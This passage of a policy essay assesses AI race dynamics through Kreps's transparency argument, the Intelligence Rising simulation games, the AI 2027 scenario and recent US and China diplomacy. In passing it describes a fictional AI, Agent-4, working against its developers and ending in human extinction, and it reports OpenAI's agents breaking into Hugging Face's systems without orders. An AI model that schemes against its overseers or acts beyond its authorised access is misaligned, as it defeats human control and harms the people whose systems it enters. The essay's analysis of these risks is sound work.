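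Kreps's argument requires enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress, through published test results or the energy that data centres use. She acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing more than its rival. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the next chapter that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners. The collection's editors suggest that such pressure might also make transparency less likely, which would remove the benefit Kreps expects from speed.

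Her historical example also fits her argument poorly. She describes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as results of deep uncertainty. But both superpowers had nuclear weapons by 1949, and the Cuban crisis came 13 years later, so the arrival of the technology did not end the uncertainty about how each side would use it. The same might be true of AGI, particularly if it keeps improving after it arrives.

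Uncertainty can also restrain a government. In the race models, a strong team that didn't know a rival was close took fewer risks than one that knew. Kreps's argument is stronger when a state wrongly believes it is about to lose, because more openness could then prevent an attack.

### Intelligence Rising

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 games included people working or training in AI development or governance.

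In each turn, every team assigns its researchers to projects and takes up to two other actions, such as blockading Taiwan or hiring a competitor's staff. A team can keep its choices secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is radically transformative AI, which is roughly equivalent to AGI.

Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the games, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no count, and the facilitators filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. Late in a game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in hacking, so the second side had the means and the motive to steal. Teams that had done well throughout sometimes discovered near the end that their secrets had been stolen. Some thefts led to escalating attacks and others to negotiations. Sometimes nobody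 reacted, and both sides deployed their AI.

Several teams often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn of the game. Each then rolled separately for whether its system was safe, and a single unsafe system led to a bad ending. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64% with two systems and 51% with three. Near-simultaneous arrival is therefore dangerous in the game even if every team is as careful as a lone winner would be.

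In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked with hackers or troops to stop the leader from finishing. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite these games as evidence that runners-up regularly enter direct military conflict. That claim is somewhat stronger than the original account, because some of the attacks were cyber operations.

No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and when they did, somebody usually broke the agreement. Games went best when the players built trust early or paused before the final stage. Over the years, the facilitators came to think that a treaty guaranteeing each state's autonomy after AGI was critical, because without one the losing side had reason to fear for its existence.

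### How the design affects the results

Some of these results depend heavily on the rules. Each turn represents two years, since the American presidential election comes every two turns. Two teams that reach the most advanced AI in the same turn might be a week apart or almost two years apart, and the rules make no distinction. The game therefore provides little evidence of how often a real second project would arrive before the first had secured its advantage.

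The facilitator can also introduce independent discoveries. If no team has published a necessary breakthrough, the facilitator may announce that somebody else has made it, and several teams can then use it at once. This is a reasonable way to keep a game moving, but it means the designers decided how easily ideas spread.

The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end. They also built the game so that companies would get ahead of governments unless governments acted early. The rules therefore partly explain the finding that governments usually react too slowly. The game's design also partly explains the broken agreements, because facilitators sometimes asked each team in private whether it wanted to cheat.

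Unlike presidents, players have victory conditions to meet and know the session will end soon, so they don't have to live with the results of a war or a broken treaty. Most players came from Europe or North America, including those who played China. The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they discuss how this may have influenced the stories.

The players' refusal to delay deployment is harder to dismiss. Many of them already worried about the risks of AI, so ignorance doesn't explain why they went ahead. The victory conditions may explain it, but real leaders also have strong reasons to want to win. The games are most useful for showing how a series of sensible-looking decisions could end in war, though they can't show how likely that series is.

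### AI 2027 and the theft of Agent-2

AI 2027, the scenario for which Dean wrote his security forecast, was published by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors in April 2025 and follows one such sequence in detail. In the story, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 is a model that greatly speeds up AI research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but they do little damage because China has already moved many of its chips to a well-protected site. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

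The theft keeps China in the race, but China doesn't catch up because it still has fewer chips. By October the Chinese project is about two months behind, and OpenBrain's staff have found evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to slow down.

The story has two endings. In one, the committee carries on because China is so close, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down, and the government transfers much of the computing power of other American companies to OpenBrain so that it can keep its lead despite the delay. OpenBrain builds a safer system, and the two countries make a deal.

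AI 2027 dramatizes Aschenbrenner's argument, because the United States survives in the second ending by enlarging its lead and then using the extra time for safety work. The scenario also illustrates the weakness of sabotage as a deterrent, since the first attacks fail and the Chinese project continues. But the date of the theft, the failure of the cyberattacks and the two-month gap are all assumptions. If OpenBrain had been 18 months ahead, or if China's chips had been easier to sabotage, the same characters could have made different decisions.

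AI 2027 and Intelligence Rising agree that theft would be common and would increase hostility. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both come from people who already worried about AI races and both assume that progress accelerates sharply near the end. In a game where AGI took ten years to change the military balance, the losing side would have less reason to attack.

### What Washington and Beijing are doing

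Neither government's conduct fits these scenarios closely. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also find that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States, many of them in the technology industry.

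American rhetoric is more competitive. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win at any cost would be unlikely to do. Its later restrictions on overseas data centres fit a race better. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

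The two states' public conduct is limited evidence of what either is doing in secret, because a government that had started a covert AGI programme or placed malicious software in a rival's data centres would behave much the same way in public.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. China's statement used the more modest name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement set no limit on development of the kind Katzke and Futerman propose, and it came in the same month as the American agencies' accusations of distillation.

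The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures to taking over private projects. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise by the companies to police themselves. A few days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. In Intelligence Rising, American governments also tended to seek partnerships with companies and to attempt nationalisation only late in the game, if at all.

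The incident channel may be more useful than its modest scope suggests. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese developer's systems without orders, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, Beijing could easily mistake the attack for state sabotage, especially if the gap between the two countries' projects were small. Washington could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened, although Beijing might not believe it.
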